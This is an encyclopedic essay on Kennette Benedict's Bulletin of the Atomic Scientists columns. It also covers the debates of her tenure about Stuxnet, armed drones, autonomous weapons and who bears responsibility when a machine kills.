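# Kennette Benedict's Bulletin columns on drones, military robots and autonomous weapons

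## Kennette Benedict and her column in the Bulletin

Kennette Benedict is an American political scientist who ran the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about nuclear weapons and other man-made dangers, from October 2005 to February 2015. She also wrote a regular column for it. During those years the United States was killing suspected militants in Pakistan and elsewhere with missiles fired from drones, and campaigners began to call for a ban on "killer robots", weapons that would pick their own targets. The *Bulletin* published articles on both. Benedict's own part in that debate is harder to establish, because nearly all of her columns that turn up today are about nuclear power and nuclear disarmament. The one exception is about cyberweapons.

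### From political science to the Bulletin

Benedict took her doctorate in political science at Stanford in 1980, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's timeline of her career. She did not train in weapons or international relations. Her supervisors were the behavioural social scientists James G. March and Heinz Eulau, according to Peter Schwartz, who profiled her for the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation devoted to nuclear disarmament. She taught organisational behaviour and American politics at the University of Illinois.

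Benedict describes what came next in a conversation with John Mecklin, the magazine's editor in chief, which its 80th anniversary issue carried under the title *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025). In 1987 Ruth Adams, a former editor of the Bulletin, hired her at the MacArthur Foundation, a large grant-maker in Chicago. Benedict became director of its international security programme in 1991 (the museum's timeline gives March 1992) and stayed until 2005. Schwartz puts the programme's grants at more than $25 million a year. Some MacArthur money went to the Bulletin, so she had been helping to fund the magazine for years before she took it over.

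Scientists from the Manhattan Project, which had built the atomic bomb, founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in Chicago in 1945 to tell the public what the bomb could do. Two years later they turned their newsletter into a magazine, and the artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to one of them, drew a clock close to midnight for the cover, which became the Doomsday Clock. Midnight stands for catastrophe, and the minute hand shows how near the Bulletin judges the world to be to it. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Kennette Benedict's Interview*, recorded in November 2016, Benedict said that Langsdorf had picked the first setting, seven minutes to midnight, for its looks, and that probably nobody expected the hand to move. It moved in 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test. By 1953 it stood at two minutes to midnight, and in 1991, as the Cold War was ending,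 it stood at seventeen. A board of science and security experts has decided the setting since a reorganisation in 2008. In August 2026 the Bulletin showed the Clock at 85 seconds to midnight.

### Why a nuclear magazine took up other technologies

The Clock was a large part of what drew Benedict to the job. By 2005, she told Mecklin, nuclear weapons were getting less political attention because the attacks of September 2001 had shifted the focus to terrorism. The magazine was also short of money. But MacArthur's communications staff thought the Clock was a superb way to reach the public, and she had seen the press report its move in 1998, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons.

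Benedict wanted the Doomsday Clock to be redesigned, more prominent, and able to reflect more than the risk of nuclear war. Persuading the board took a long time. On 17 January 2007, at a transatlantic press event that the Royal Society in London co-hosted, the Bulletin unveiled a Clock that also covered climate change and other technologies.

Some board members objected that this would dilute the Bulletin's mission, and the *Chicago Tribune* made much the same complaint about adding climate change. Board members were still arguing about it when Mecklin arrived in 2011. Their worry has some force, because when a clock measures several dangers, an onlooker cannot tell from the hand alone which of them has grown. In her 2016 interview, for example, Benedict attributed the move to three minutes to midnight to a combination of stalled nuclear reductions and weak international action on climate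 change.

Benedict answered the objectors by appealing to the magazine's history. She told Mecklin that the wider interest was "already in the DNA of the Bulletin" and that she "just needed to elevate it to the Clock". The early issues support her first claim. Eugene Rabinowitch, the founding editor, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the bomb to be "only the first of many dangerous presents from Pandora's box of modern science". The magazine ran a cover story on global warming in 1978, and Benedict told Schwartz that it had published on carbon dioxide and climate as early as the late 1950s. She also saw the change as narrowing the magazine's focus. The Bulletin she inherited also covered human rights and regional conflicts, and she wanted it to return to subjects where scientists had something particular to say.

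None of this fully answers the complaint about the Clock. The founders' worries about many technologies justify the magazine in writing about them, but do not show that one image of doom suits them all. The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, made this criticism soon after Benedict stepped down. Its critic accepted the doomsday metaphor for nuclear war, a single stark peril that invites moral revulsion and abolition, but found it a poor framework for the other issues the Bulletin had taken up. Autonomous weapons are arguably more like nuclear weapons than climate change is, since states could in principle outlaw them as they have outlawed chemical weapons.

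The Bulletin took up artificial intelligence later, and Benedict and Mecklin each give the other much of the credit. She recalled that it was one of the first things he talked about when he joined, that she also thought it important, and that he was the one who "really took it on". Mecklin traced his interest to about 2006, when he was attending evening talks at a Florida research institute. In 2011, he said, the Bulletin covered nuclear issues, climate and biosecurity. Biosecurity eventually became "disruptive technologies", and he saw the new name as an opening for AI. He said the magazine was running stories on the ethics of AI "fairly early", and that the expansion grew out of Benedict's earlier decisions.

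Schwartz's profile presents AI as part of the mission Benedict set for the magazine after taking over. This probably oversimplifies what happened, because Benedict credits the push to a man who arrived six years after she did. The danger Mecklin describes is superintelligence, a machine capable enough that it might dominate or destroy humanity. Nobody in the conversation mentions armed drones or military robots.

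### Dating the column

The Bulletin had given up its print edition to save money and reach younger readers, its print-minded editors had left one by one, and for about three weeks Benedict had no editor. She then hired Mindy Kay Bricker, who persuaded her to write a monthly column "to provide more content". According to the notes to the conversation, Bricker was editor in chief from 2011 to 2013, so the column is unlikely to have started before 2011.

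The earliest piece found under Benedict's name, *The Road Not Taken* (2011) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, fits that date. A University of Chicago site on nuclear affairs posted its opening on 28 March 2011. In the piece, Benedict asked whether that month's disaster at the Fukushima nuclear plant could put the world on a path to nuclear transparency. Nothing from 2009 or 2010 turned up.

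The same site, run from the University of Chicago, lists four Bulletin pieces by her with at least approximate dates, all on nuclear subjects. In another column, from June 2012, she compared cyberweapons such as Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, with the first atomic bombs. The evidence used here for that column is a Fox News report, which the security-training company KnowBe4 quoted in *Foxnews reported on June 15, 2012*.

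| Date | Title | Subject | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2011 | The Road Not Taken | Fukushima and nuclear transparency | Opening, in reposts |
| Between March 2011 and December 2012 | The banality of death by nuclear power | The cost of fighting terrorism set against the response to nuclear accidents | A few lines, in a repost |
| June 2012 | Title not given in the press report | Cyberweapons and the first atomic bombs | Second hand, from Fox News |
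| 2012, by December | Civil disobedience | Protesters who broke through security at the Oak Ridge nuclear site | Opening, in a repost |
| By March 2014 | Why vote for nuclear disarmament? | Why heads of state need help to cut arsenals | Opening, in a repost |
| 26 March 2014 | The myth of absolute safety | The causes of the Fukushima disaster | Full text |

Searches found no column by Benedict on armed drones, military robots or autonomous weapons. This is only weak evidence that she never wrote one, because the table lists six columns, while a monthly column from March 2011 to February 2015 would come to 48. The true total may be higher, since the museum's profile already describes her as a senior adviser and as still writing regularly.

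The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Kennette Benedict* page credits her with "numerous columns and articles" on nuclear weapons and disarmament, nuclear power, climate change and global governance. The Pearson Institute's *Kennette Benedict*, a University of Chicago biography, has nearly the same list, without climate change. Neither list includes drones, but both also omit cyberweapons, which she certainly wrote about, so they could have omitted a single column on drones too.

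### How she argued about a dangerous technology

The one column available in full, *The myth of absolute safety* (2014), is about the Fukushima power station, but it is the best guide to how Benedict thought about dangerous technology. It discusses the findings of an independent Japanese commission, which blamed the accident more on human failings than on the earthquake and tsunami. Japan's nuclear industry had to win over a public that remembered Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so business leaders and officials promised complete safety. In time the companies and their regulators came to believe the promise. Every improvement then became awkward, because upgrading a plant or rehearsing for an accident meant admitting that the plant had not been perfectly safe before.

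Her example is a 2008 decision by Tepco, the company that ran the Fukushima nuclear plant. Tepco had simulations suggesting that a tsunami could reach 52 feet. Higher sea walls would have taken about four years to build and cost several billion yen, which the company could afford. A manager who helped choose plant sites observed that if Tepco visibly sacrificed the scenery for safety, local people might start asking questions about the plant. Tepco did not build the walls, and the Fukushima accident later drove 150,000 people from their homes.

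Benedict saw a vicious circle in this. Reassurance leads the public to treat any leak as a betrayal, and people protest. The industry then makes stronger claims and hides more, so the next revelation does even more damage. She proposed open debate, including public forums on where to put plants and waste. Some of this retells the commission's analysis, but she also attends to how an organisation comes to believe its own publicity, as one would expect from someone who had taught organisational behaviour. Her concern with secrecy and what citizens can do about it recurs in the other pieces, as far as their openings show.

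In the column, she also called nuclear power "the most dangerous on earth" among technologies, and she had said almost exactly the same thing in March 2011. Her views on new weapons are likely to start from her views on nuclear technology.

### Drones, autonomous weapons and the human in the loop

Other people wrote the Bulletin's articles on robotic weapons from Benedict's last full year in charge, and two of those articles matter for the vocabulary. In *Stopping killer robots*, Mark Gubrud (2014) defined autonomous weapons and argued for strict limits on them. In *From nuclear bombs to killer robots*, Emma Hansen (2014) compared drones and robots with the atomic bomb. Benedict was publisher when both appeared, but she did not necessarily share their views.

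An *armed drone* is an aircraft with no one on board, flown from a distance by a person who decides when to fire. The National Interest's *Let the Robots Do It* describes their use in the hunt for militants in northwest Pakistan. One person flew the aircraft, which sent back video of a possible target, and another person with enough authority decided whether to kill the target with a missile.

An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This is nearly Gubrud's wording, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used a similar definition to explain why such weapons "are not the same as drones" (CNAS 2015). Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* gives a later example. In July 2017, the Russian arms maker Kalashnikov announced that it had begun to develop a machine gun with a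 camera and a neural network that would make its own "shoot/no-shoot" decisions. *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz 2016) stated that autonomous weapons "do not generally exist today". So while Benedict ran the Bulletin, the debate over killer robots was mostly about what might come, whereas the debate over drones was about killings already under way.

A weapon has a *human in the loop* if it cannot attack until a person approves that attack, though it may do much of the work of finding the target. In an example from Yale Scientific's *restricting the robotic arms race* (2014), a drone is targeting a site when its operator notices a funeral gathering nearby, judges that too many civilians could die, and calls off the strike.

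The United States also kept a human in the loop when it flew armed drones, as Hansen pointed out, so the terms overlap. "Drone" refers to a kind of aircraft, while "human in the loop" describes who makes the decision. The same aircraft can therefore change category without looking any different. In the fully automated version that *The National Interest* imagined, programmers would give a drone criteria for recognising a target, and it would fire without human approval when something on the ground met them.

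## New weapons compared with the atomic bomb

Benedict's one known column on a new weapon was about Stuxnet, a computer program that attacked whatever matched its criteria without a person's approval. Stuxnet spread between Windows computers on USB drives and exploited four flaws unknown to Microsoft, according to *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of attacks on industrial machinery. It searched for particular models of Siemens controller, the small computers that ran the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It drove the centrifuges through speeds at which they vibrate destructively, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It may have damaged about 1,000 centrifuges, a tenth of those in operation, between November 2009 and late January 2010.

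Security researchers found the worm in 2010 and soon suspected the United States and Israel. On 1 June 2012 the *New York Times* confirmed this, citing interviews with unnamed officials from both countries. ProPublica, summarising the report that day, said that the operation, code-named Olympic Games, began under George W. Bush and that Barack Obama chose to accelerate it. Benedict's column appeared two weeks later.

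### The parallel with 1945

According to Fox News (2012), Benedict called the parallels with the invention and first use of the atomic bomb "eerie" in the column. She said that the bomb's builders had been partly in a race to beat others, and that political leaders were once again urging scientists to invent weapons whose consequences they understood poorly. Scientists were again warning of the dangers, she said, and governments were building and releasing the weapons anyway, without warning or discussion. She thought this might be "another watershed moment" like the one Einstein had in mind when he said that everything had changed except the way people think.

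Benedict also saw an irony in Stuxnet. The first acknowledged military use of cyberwarfare was supposed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and so "a new age of mass destruction will begin" in the effort to end the old one. The journalist Kim Zetter later quoted the passage in a book on Stuxnet, and CISAC's *Stuxnet*, an account of a talk Zetter gave at Stanford, also includes it.

Before Benedict made the comparison, WeLiveSecurity (2010), a security company's blog, asked in October 2010 whether Stuxnet was a "ground zero" comparable to Trinity, the first atomic test. A companion article in SC Magazine quoted a 1945 petition in which atomic scientists asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen the surrender terms in detail and refused them. They warned that a nation that set the precedent of using the bomb might be responsible for "opening the door to an era of devastation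 on an unimaginable scale".

That argument about precedent often accompanies the atomic comparison, but neither report of Benedict's column attributes it to her. The reports also don't include a prediction from her that rivals would copy Stuxnet, although "a new age" of destruction would need more than one country to take part. She probably knew the argument well, since scientists from the same project as the petitioners founded her magazine. But it was the petitioners' argument, and other people applied it to Stuxnet in 2012.

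### Secrecy and the missing debate

The phrase "secret programs" is Fox's, but Benedict's complaint about the lack of discussion depends on secrecy, which was extensive. The United States tested the worm in secret Energy Department laboratories, on old centrifuges that Libya had handed over in 2003. For years the Iranians blamed their own workers or faulty equipment. Even Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, said that she had learned more from a book by the *Times* reporter David Sanger than from her post. emptywheel's *DiFi Admits She Okayed Unleashing 21st Century WMD with Inadequate Details* quotes the remark from a *San Francisco Chronicle* piece.

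A government can fairly keep a sabotage operation secret in advance, but Congress and the public could still have discussed, without mentioning Natanz, whether the country should attack other states' machinery with software at all. Feinstein's complaint is harder to answer than the public's, because overseeing secret programmes was her job.

That December, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made the best criticism of the whole comparison. *In Defense of Stuxnet* (Lewis, 2012) argued that nothing new had happened. Armed forces had made cyberattacks since the 1990s, when the United States used them against Serbia and against Iraqi air defences. A 2005 experiment at Idaho National Laboratory had already shown that software could wreck machinery. Perhaps forty states had military cyber capabilities or were acquiring them.

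If Lewis is right, 2012 was not a turning point. But he also wrote that most of these programmes were "shrouded in secrecy" and that earlier cyber conflict had been largely hidden from the public. This strengthens Benedict's complaint, because it means governments had been using such weapons for about twenty years with little public discussion.

The comparison is too generous to cyberweapons in one respect, because public debate about the atomic bomb started almost as soon as the first one fell. Miller, in *Cyber Threats, Nuclear Analogies?*, a 2017 study of how closely the two technologies resemble each other, recounts that Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima sixteen hours afterwards. Eleanor Roosevelt wrote about its implications in her newspaper column two days later. According to Zetter, the first version of Stuxnet was released in 2007, so Americans waited about five years to read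 that their government was behind it.

Benedict's point about poorly understood consequences holds up only in part. In his statement, Truman spoke of destroying docks, factories and communications, and Miller takes this as a sign that the government had not fully grasped what the bomb did to cities. Stuxnet's makers were also surprised when a programming error exposed their code in 2010. But they controlled the worm's effects much better than its spread. Lewis pointed out that they had written it carefully to avoid collateral damage, and that it damaged only one of the many systems it infected around the world.

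The race to build the weapon first is the weakest of Benedict's parallels. In the accounts of Stuxnet, the Americans were trying to slow Iran's enrichment, not to build a cyberweapon before somebody else did. Zetter says enrichment had sped up in 2008, raising fears that Iran would have enough uranium for a bomb by 2010.

### Whether first use sets a precedent

According to the *Times*, Obama repeatedly said that if the United States admitted to Stuxnet, terrorists and hostile states would have a justification for their own attacks. The paper also reported that he knew he was taking the country into new territory, as earlier presidents had with atomic weapons, intercontinental missiles and drones.

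Lewis thought the worry was misplaced. He argued that fear of a military response held back states that could wreck American machinery with software, and that Stuxnet did not change their calculation. If they did attack, they might cite Stuxnet in public, but this would be "an excuse, not part of their decision making".

There are two claims here: that first use makes further attacks more likely, and that the first user loses its standing to object. The second is much easier to defend. Lewis denied the first but more or less conceded the second when he granted that others might cite Stuxnet, and Zetter meant the second when she said that the United States had lost "the moral high ground".

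On the first claim, Lewis's argument depends on attackers expecting to be caught. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Obama ordered Stuxnet cyberattack, reports say. Did it leave US vulnerable?*, he predicted that attribution "will not be a problem". Stuxnet is a difficult case for his argument because its victims did not know for years that they were under attack.

Later attacks do not settle the matter. On 15 August 2012, two months after Benedict's column, the Shamoon program wiped between 30,000 and 35,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Many people suspected Iran. If they were right, the attack may have been revenge for Stuxnet, and a country can take revenge without caring about precedent. Lewis had also said that Iran might accept more risk than Russia or China. The next publicly documented attack to destroy industrial equipment hit a German steel mill, and *Cyber security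 of OT networks* treats that attack as outside conflict between states.

People also disagreed about whether rivals could copy the weapon. ProPublica warned that any government or capable hacker could now make a variant, and Siemens confirmed that the flaws Stuxnet used at Natanz existed at thousands of other sites. Lewis answered that such weapons usually work only once, because engineers fix the flaws after an attack exposes them. His argument depends on plant operators installing the fixes. Misha Glenny, a journalist who writes about cybercrime, worried more about the example Stuxnet set than about its code. In a *New York Times* article excerpted in The Kurzweil Library's *A weapon we can’t control*, he wrote that Stuxnet had "fired the starting gun in a new arms race". If Lewis's count of forty states is roughly right, many states had joined that race before Stuxnet.

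### The objection from destructive power

Lewis called the comparison with Hiroshima "fallacious". Even a small nuclear weapon has immense destructive power, whereas a cyberattack is more like a missile with a modest payload, and Stuxnet killed nobody. In February 2016, a year after Benedict retired, the Bulletin itself published a longer version of the objection. Cirenza (2016), in *The flawed analogy between nuclear and cyber deterrence*, was replying to American officials who had begun to base policy on the likeness. Deterrence works, he argued, when an enemy believes that an attack will bring unbearable retaliation, and he gave three reasons why cyberweapons do not produce that belief:

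- **Destructiveness.** Stuxnet was the largest known weapon of its kind to cause physical damage, and it broke a thousand centrifuges.
- **Certainty.** A nuclear warhead has a known effect. A cyberweapon depends on flaws in the target's defences, so it may stop working the day somebody repairs them.
- **Debate.** Decades of argument in government, universities and think tanks gave nuclear powers a shared idea of what the weapons were for. The public debate on cyberweapons was in its infancy.

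These are good reasons not to rely on cyber deterrence. They count less against Benedict, who, as far as the reports show, said nothing about deterrence. Her phrase about a new age of mass destruction is harder to defend, because cyberweapons had caused no mass destruction by 2016. Cirenza allowed that this could change as power grids and transport came to depend more on computers. Benedict's complaint about secrecy and lack of discussion does not depend on comparing death tolls, and neither does the petitioners' argument about precedent.

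Cirenza and Benedict both note the lack of public discussion about cyberweapons, but he treats it as a difference from nuclear weapons and she treats it as a similarity. They differ because he had in mind the nuclear debate as it stood after decades of work, while she was thinking of 1945, when the public did not know the bomb existed and so could not discuss it.

### Armed drones

Applying the comparison to drones and robots is a test of Benedict's reasoning, not a report of her views.

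The complaint about secrecy applies fairly well to armed drones, though the secrets were of a different kind. People in northwest Pakistan knew that missiles were hitting them, but the American government withheld official information about casualties and about accountability for mistakes. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, described this information as central to the debate when it introduced a Bulletin article by Rachel Stohl on the drone programme. The writer Steve Coll thought that by hiding the details the Obama administration had let others tell the story of the drone war. A Council on Foreign Relations review of Zetter's book said that the same was happening with cyberattacks.

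The public debate about drones came after years of strikes and lacked basic facts. Drones also gave leaders a new way to avoid such debate. Brookings' *Military Robotics and Ethics* opens with a president arguing that his country was not at war because his forces were using only robotic weapons.

Several people applied the argument from precedent directly to drones. Kai Bird, a biographer of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, said that the United States was setting a precedent for using drones anywhere, on or off the battlefield. He called the technology "boy scout stuff", Schikowski reported in *Kai Bird*, an item in *The Nation*. In *When the Whole World Has Drones*, Roberts (2013) wrote that America's covert strikes had given "friends and foes a green light" to do the same across borders.

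Other countries followed. By July 2011 at least 50 had bought or developed military drones of some kind, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Common Dreams (2011). Far fewer had used armed drones. Geographical Imaginations' *Drone Wars* reports that the campaign group Drone Wars UK counted three such states in 2013 (the United States, Britain and Israel) and nine more about five years later, along with five non-state groups. By comparison, nine states have nuclear weapons about eighty years after Hiroshima.

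It is hard to say how much of this was due to the American example. Armed drones are useful and fairly cheap, so states would probably have wanted them anyway. Precedent seems more likely to affect how a state uses its drones, such as whether it feels free to kill people in a country it is not at war with.

Drones are cheap, and this is also where the comparison with the atomic bomb is weakest. Miller notes that in the early nuclear years fissile material was scarce, experts were few, and the American government kept a domestic monopoly on the technology for more than a decade. Governments could try to slow the bomb's spread by guarding the material and the knowledge. Drones need no rare material and have many makers. A recent forum post, *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, puts the price of an attack drone at $500 and attributes 80 percent of the casualties in the Ukraine war to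 drone strikes. But this difference arguably makes precedent matter more, because states that cannot keep a weapon out of other hands have to rely more on shared rules about using it, and the first users help set those rules.

Comparing a new weapon to the atomic bomb can also mislead by helping to sell the weapon, a problem Benedict's critics did not raise. The Common Dreams essay placed drones in a series of weapons that enthusiasts had hailed as a path to victory and peace, including the atomic bomb, the "electronic battlefield" of the Vietnam War and Ronald Reagan's missile shield.

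### Autonomous weapons

The complaint about missing debate mostly does not apply to autonomous weapons. Campaigners were demanding a ban by 2013 and diplomats were discussing one in 2014, when such weapons generally did not yet exist. The petitioners of 1945, by contrast, had to write in secret to a president who was weeks away from using the bomb.

The forecast that rivals will follow looks stronger. The Broker, a Dutch magazine on global affairs, published a warning that falling prices and easier technology would bring a robotic arms race that would be hard to stop. In *Killing Made Easy* (2012), the roboticist Noel Sharkey reported that the number of military ground robots in use had risen from 150 in 2004 to between 6,000 and 12,000. People steered these machines, so they were not autonomous weapons, but they show how little there would be for a government to guard. The first ground robot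 to injure or kill anyone was a small, fairly cheap vehicle that looked like a toy truck and was mainly used to look for explosives under cars.

The first use of an autonomous weapon could still be secret. Stuxnet arguably meets the definition of such a weapon, because after its release it found and attacked its target with no further human decision. It is a mild example, since its makers had chosen Natanz beforehand and it broke machines, not people. But its victims could not tell from the broken centrifuges that a program was responsible. Similarly, people attacked by a drone could not tell from the explosion whether an operator had approved the strike or the software had fired by itself.

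## Who is responsible when a drone or a robot kills

No column by Benedict on this question has turned up, so her readers would have met it through other writers. Those writers objected to how secretly, remotely and easily a person could choose to fire from an armed drone. Their complaint about autonomous weapons was that no person chooses the particular attack that kills.

### Drone strikes in Pakistan

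Much of the debate about drones concerned the CIA's campaign in Pakistan. In April 2013, Peter Bergen of the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave a Senate subcommittee yearly figures for the campaign, which his team had compiled from news reports.

| Year | US drone strikes in Pakistan | Estimated deaths | Of these, civilians or people of unknown status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 36 | 229–347 | 72–82 |
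| 2009 | 54 | 354–721 | 110–216 |
| 2010 | 122 | 611–1,028 | 54–71 |
| 2011 | 73 | 367–600 | 87–100 |
| 2012 | 48 | 221–349 | 24–36 |
| 2013, to mid-April | 12 | 47–58 | 3–5 |

The CIA had started the programme to kill al-Qaeda and Taliban leaders who were hard to capture. By April 2013 its strikes had killed 55 confirmed leaders in Pakistan, about 2 percent of everyone they killed there. About a third of the strikes under George W. Bush killed a leader, but fewer than 13 percent of those under Barack Obama did. Many of the strikes under Obama were "signature strikes", which targeted groups of unidentified men because they were behaving suspiciously.

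The political philosopher Michael Walzer thought the weapon itself encouraged this kind of drift. Walzer (2016), in *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare*, argued that the same moral rules apply to a drone as to a sniper's rifle. The attacker must aim at a known person, put agents at risk to learn who is nearby, and not kill civilians out of proportion to the value of the target. His example of restraint came from the search for Osama bin Laden after the bombing of the USS *Cole* in 2000. The CIA found bin Laden's camp in Afghanistan, but surveillance photographs showed children's swings outside some of the huts, and the United States did not attack.

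Drones remove several of the usual reasons for hesitating to strike. The operator is in no danger, there are no funerals at home, and a president can strike in secret without asking the public for anything. Leaders will therefore want to strike more often, and will be tempted to relax the rules that limit strikes. Walzer's main evidence was a *New York Times* report from May 2012 that Obama had adopted a method of counting all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants. Under that method, the presence of a male bystander of military age was no longer a reason not to fire. Walzer allowed that the administration might since have dropped the method, and said that secrecy made it impossible to tell.

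Bergen's figures support the claim about frequency better than the claim about rules. Strikes more than tripled between 2008 and 2010, yet the estimated number of civilians and unknowns killed fell. Bergen credited smaller munitions, drones that could watch a target for longer, and an order from Obama tightening how the CIA chose targets. But the press got most of its information from Pakistani officials and local villagers. If these sources too tended to assume that young men near a militant were militants, some of the drop is not real. For the whole campaign, the Long War Journal counted 153 civilian deaths, New America 258 to 307, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism 411 to 884.

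The number of strikes also fell after 2010, although drones had become no harder to use. Bergen suggested that objections from the State Department, closer oversight by Congress and the loss of a base in Pakistan had all contributed. This fits Walzer's view that political will can restrain the use of drones. He did not support a ban, which he thought nobody could enforce. He wanted published rules, regular review by officials independent of the president and the CIA, and "known government officials" who would answer for attacks that went badly wrong.

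The objection to killing from a distance is weaker. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher who became one of the best-known critics of autonomous weapons, dismissed it in an interview, *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*. He said that crossbows and cruise missiles also kill from afar, and that drone operators might be more reluctant to kill than a bomber's crew because they usually see what happens to the people they hit.

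He was more troubled by the lack of risk to the operator. Traditionally, soldiers may kill enemy soldiers because the enemy threatens them, but a Taliban fighter does not threaten an operator in Nevada. Paul Kahn of Yale concluded that killing without risk requires the stricter justification that police officers need. Sparrow was not sure that threat could explain everything, since soldiers may attack sleeping enemies, but he thought it made a real difference if an enemy wanted to do harm but had no capacity to do it.

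### The soldiers who try to surrender

In a 2007 article, Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A human who did this would face a war-crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when an aircraft does it. Simpson and Müller quote the passage in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015). Responsibility is easier to assign for some other weapons.

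Suppose first that a pilot sees the white flags and drops the bombs anyway. The pilot is responsible, and so is the commander if she ordered the attack or did too little to prevent it. If she did everything feasible to prevent it and the pilot disobeyed her, only the pilot is responsible. The programmer and the manufacturer could be responsible only if their equipment misled somebody, for example by showing the pilot a different column.

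When a drone carries the bombs, the operator takes the pilot's place, and the moral answer hardly changes because, as Sparrow put it, "it is really the human being that kills, using the device". The operator sees the soldiers only through a camera and a screen, so a fault by the programmer or the manufacturer is more likely to matter. The bigger change is practical. If the CIA was flying the drone, the public may never learn who gave the order, and so may be unable to hold the responsible person to account.

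With an autonomous weapon, the operator may have only launched the aircraft hours earlier. The commander ordered a patrol of the area, the programmer wrote software that passed its tests, and the manufacturer delivered what the army had asked for. Any of them could still be at fault, for example if the commander knew that nearby enemy units were surrendering or the manufacturer hid a failed test. Responsibility is harder to assign if they all did their jobs properly and the aircraft still bombed the soldiers.

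Sparrow thought that people can still be responsible when a machine picks the target. In the interview he compared a robot that reacts automatically, however sophisticated its computer, to a landmine. The responsibility lies with whoever laid the mine, ordered it or designed it, though in a large organisation it may be hard to work out who that was. His argument that responsibility disappears applies only to a robot so autonomous that people would want to say the robot itself had decided to kill. He said that none of the military robots of the time came anywhere near this.

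Sparrow's argument is therefore much narrower than campaigners' use of it. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon requires only that it choose and attack targets unaided, so it covers many machines that Sparrow would class with landmines. Human Rights Watch helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a ban. In 2020 the organization warned that programmers, manufacturers and military personnel "could all escape liability" for unlawful deaths. That warning is mainly about whom the law can hold liable. It could apply to quite a simple machine, and better law might fix the problem.

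### The responsibility gap

Sparrow's argument for a *responsibility gap*, the claim that no person can fairly be held responsible when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly, runs roughly as follows:

1. Armies may not use a weapon that is likely to cause wrongful deaths for which nobody is responsible.
2. The designers are not responsible, because they built the machine to learn from experience and act in ways they cannot predict or control.
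3. The commander is not responsible, because the machine chose the target itself, much as a disobedient soldier would.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. There is nobody else to hold responsible.
6. So armies may not use such a weapon.

If later machines could suffer, people could punish them. Sparrow argued that such a machine would probably be a full moral agent whose life mattered as much as a soldier's, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would bring no moral gain.

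Sparrow compared this gap in responsibility to the one left by child soldiers. Children are too young to bear full responsibility for what they do in battle, but he thought it would also be unfair to blame an officer who had been ordered to lead them. Even the person who conscripted them seemed to him responsible for the conscription rather than for each killing.

Simpson and Müller reject the premise about the commander, using the same example against it. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children, armed them and led them into places where they were likely to kill unjustly. Simpson and Müller hold that Kony and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for the killings. Because murder was part of Kony's purpose, they add a milder case. Someone who lets a learner driver take a car out alone is negligent, even if the learner is nearly competent. They argue that a robot's near-autonomy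 likewise does not excuse the people who send it out.

This argument is convincing when commanders know that a machine is unreliable, but less so when everyone was careful. For that case, Simpson and Müller draw a comparison with engineering. Bridge builders must make a bridge strong enough for certain loads and conditions. The driver is to blame if a seven-ton truck breaks a bridge marked for five tons, and the builder is to blame if the bridge breaks because the concrete had too much sand in it. But if a flood expected once in 300 years sweeps away a sound bridge, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because it would have been wasteful to build for such a flood. Simpson and Müller call the reliability that a system is morally or legally required to have its "tolerance level".

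For weapons, this means regulators must set the required reliability, engineers must achieve it, and commanders must use the machine only in the conditions it was built for. Whoever fails to do their part is to blame for the resulting deaths. If nobody fails, and the weapon still attacks, say, one civilian for every hundred combatants, those deaths could be tragic without being anyone's fault. The same reasoning would apply to the surrendering soldiers, who also have a right not to be attacked. One bombing would not show whether the weapon was reliable enough, just as one patient's hallucinations do not show whether a malaria drug is too dangerous to sell.

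Simpson and Müller accept that nobody is to blame for these deaths, and they reject Sparrow's opening premise. They judge a weapon by whether it distributes risk fairly, so it can be permissible even though it will sometimes kill wrongly with nobody to blame.

They explain fairness with numbers adapted from the philosopher James Lenman. If 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, about 40 will die.

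- One policy halves everybody's risk, and 20 die.
- A different policy cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people and raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. Only 11 die, but the million can object that their risk went up fivefold to make other people safer.
- Simpson and Müller add a policy that removes the risk for ten million people and halves it for the rest. Ten die, and although the benefits are unequal, nobody is worse off.

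They think killer robots could resemble the last policy. The soldiers who stay at home escape the danger entirely, and the enemy's civilians are also safer if the robots make fewer mistakes than soldiers. The civilians' risk of wrongful death must be lower from a force with robots than from an all-human force, and also as low as the technology allows.

The weak point is the assumption behind *r*₁ that the war would happen anyway. If a government goes to war only because robots have made it easier, the civilians would otherwise have had peace, and even a very accurate robot leaves them worse off. Walzer's worry about temptation therefore applies to autonomous weapons too. Simpson and Müller, whose slogan is "Regulate; don't ban", acknowledge that such weapons might make war too likely and call the objection "serious", but they leave it open.

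Sparrow expected armies to deal with the gap by making whoever orders the weapon's use strictly liable, meaning responsible for every death, foreseeable or not. He thought this was necessary if armies were to use such weapons at all, but possibly unfair to the officer. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) made a similar complaint about the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The policy makes commanders and operators responsible for keeping the weapon within the laws of war, although they cannot know exactly what situations it will meet or how it will behave.

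### Whether fewer deaths would be enough

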